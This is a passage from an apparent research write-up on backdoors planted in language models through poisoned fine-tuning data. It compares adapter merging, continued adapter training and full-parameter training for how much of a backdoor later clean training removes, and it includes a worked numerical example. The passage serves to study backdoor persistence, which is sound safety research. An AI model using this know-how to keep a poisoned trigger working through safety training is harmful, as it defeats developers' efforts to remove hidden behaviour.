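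In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to have backdoors that lasted much longer, persisting through safety training. They controlled all the data that planted the backdoors, whereas Sanderson and colleagues changed at most a few hundred of 24,500 SFT examples. This may explain why clean training was so much more effective in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. *Sleeper Agents* is about whether safety training removes a backdoor, and does not estimate how many reversed preferences would create one.

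In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data, then ran SFT and DPO. The preference data were clean, and training on them was a step that might remove the attack. Neither study can therefore provide a poisoning threshold for preference data.

### How merging changes the next stage

Suppose a poisoned first stage trains an adapter, which adds an update $\Delta_1$ to the original weights $W$. For the next stage, the developer has three main options:

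1. Merge the adapter, freeze $W+\Delta_1$ and train a new adapter. Clean training can then counter the backdoor only by adding a second update, $\Delta_2$, that opposes it.
2. Keep training the first adapter. The next stage can then shrink $\Delta_1$ directly, and the total change stays within the adapter's rank.
3. Merge the adapter and train every weight. The next stage can change $W$ and $\Delta_1$ together.

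Apart from small rounding errors, merging by itself doesn't weaken the backdoor, but it determines which weights the next stage can change.

The earlier two-input layer shows how the result can differ. Besides the triggered prompt $(1,1)$, its backdoor also fires on the harmful prompt $(1,0.5)$, which gets scores of $(1,2)$ for refusing and complying. Suppose the clean data include this second prompt, and the developer trains until its scores are back to $(3,0)$. For simplicity, each new adapter below has rank 1 and trains only $B$, with $A$ fixed:

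| Second stage | Scores on the triggered prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(-1,\,4)$ | Complies |
| New adapter with $A=(1,0)$ | $(1,\,2)$ | Complies |
| Every weight trained | $(1.4,\,1.6)$ | Narrowly complies |
| New adapter with $A=(0,1)$ | $(3,\,0)$ | Refuses |

All three methods correct the clean prompt equally well, but they leave different amounts of the backdoor. The adapter with $A=(0,1)$ responds only to the trigger direction, so its correction cancels the backdoor exactly. The adapter with $A=(1,0)$ does not respond to that direction and leaves most of the backdoor. Full-parameter training falls between them. In a real model, $A$ also changes during training, so an adapter that starts in a poor direction can improve.

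If the layer's inputs on clean prompts have no component along the trigger direction, full-parameter training with plain gradient descent does not change the layer's response to that direction, because the updates only follow directions present in those inputs. A LoRA adapter's random initial directions usually overlap slightly with the trigger direction, so training the adapter may accidentally weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

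If the developer obtains the reference model by switching the adapter off, the choice between merging and continuing also determines whether the reference contains the backdoor. It does if the developer merged the poisoned SFT adapter first. If the developer keeps training the same adapter, switching it off gives the pre-SFT model, which has no backdoor. The KL penalty would then pull the policy towards clean behaviour on any training prompt that partly activates the backdoor. It would also pull the policy away from what it usefully learned in SFT, so a developer would normally save a separate copy of the SFT model as the reference.

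An unmerged second adapter leaves the poisoned weights intact. In Sanderson and colleagues' clean PPO runs, for example, switching the adapter off would restore the SFT model, whose backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Once the adapter is merged, it can't simply be switched off, although someone with a copy could still subtract it.

QLoRA trains the adapter alongside quantised base weights, and *open instruct* recommends converting those weights back to higher precision before merging. Merging the adapter into the original weights instead would give a slightly different model from the one that was trained, and quantising the merged model again could round away small changes. A backdoor close to its threshold might work before merging and fail afterwards, or the reverse, so experiments should measure attack success on the final merged model.

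No published poisoning study appears to compare LoRA adapters with full-parameter training on the same backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues followed full-parameter SFT with either full-parameter DPO or PPO through an adapter, so the algorithm and the set of trainable weights changed together. Their results show that both combinations can suppress a lightly planted SFT backdoor, but not which one leaves more of it.
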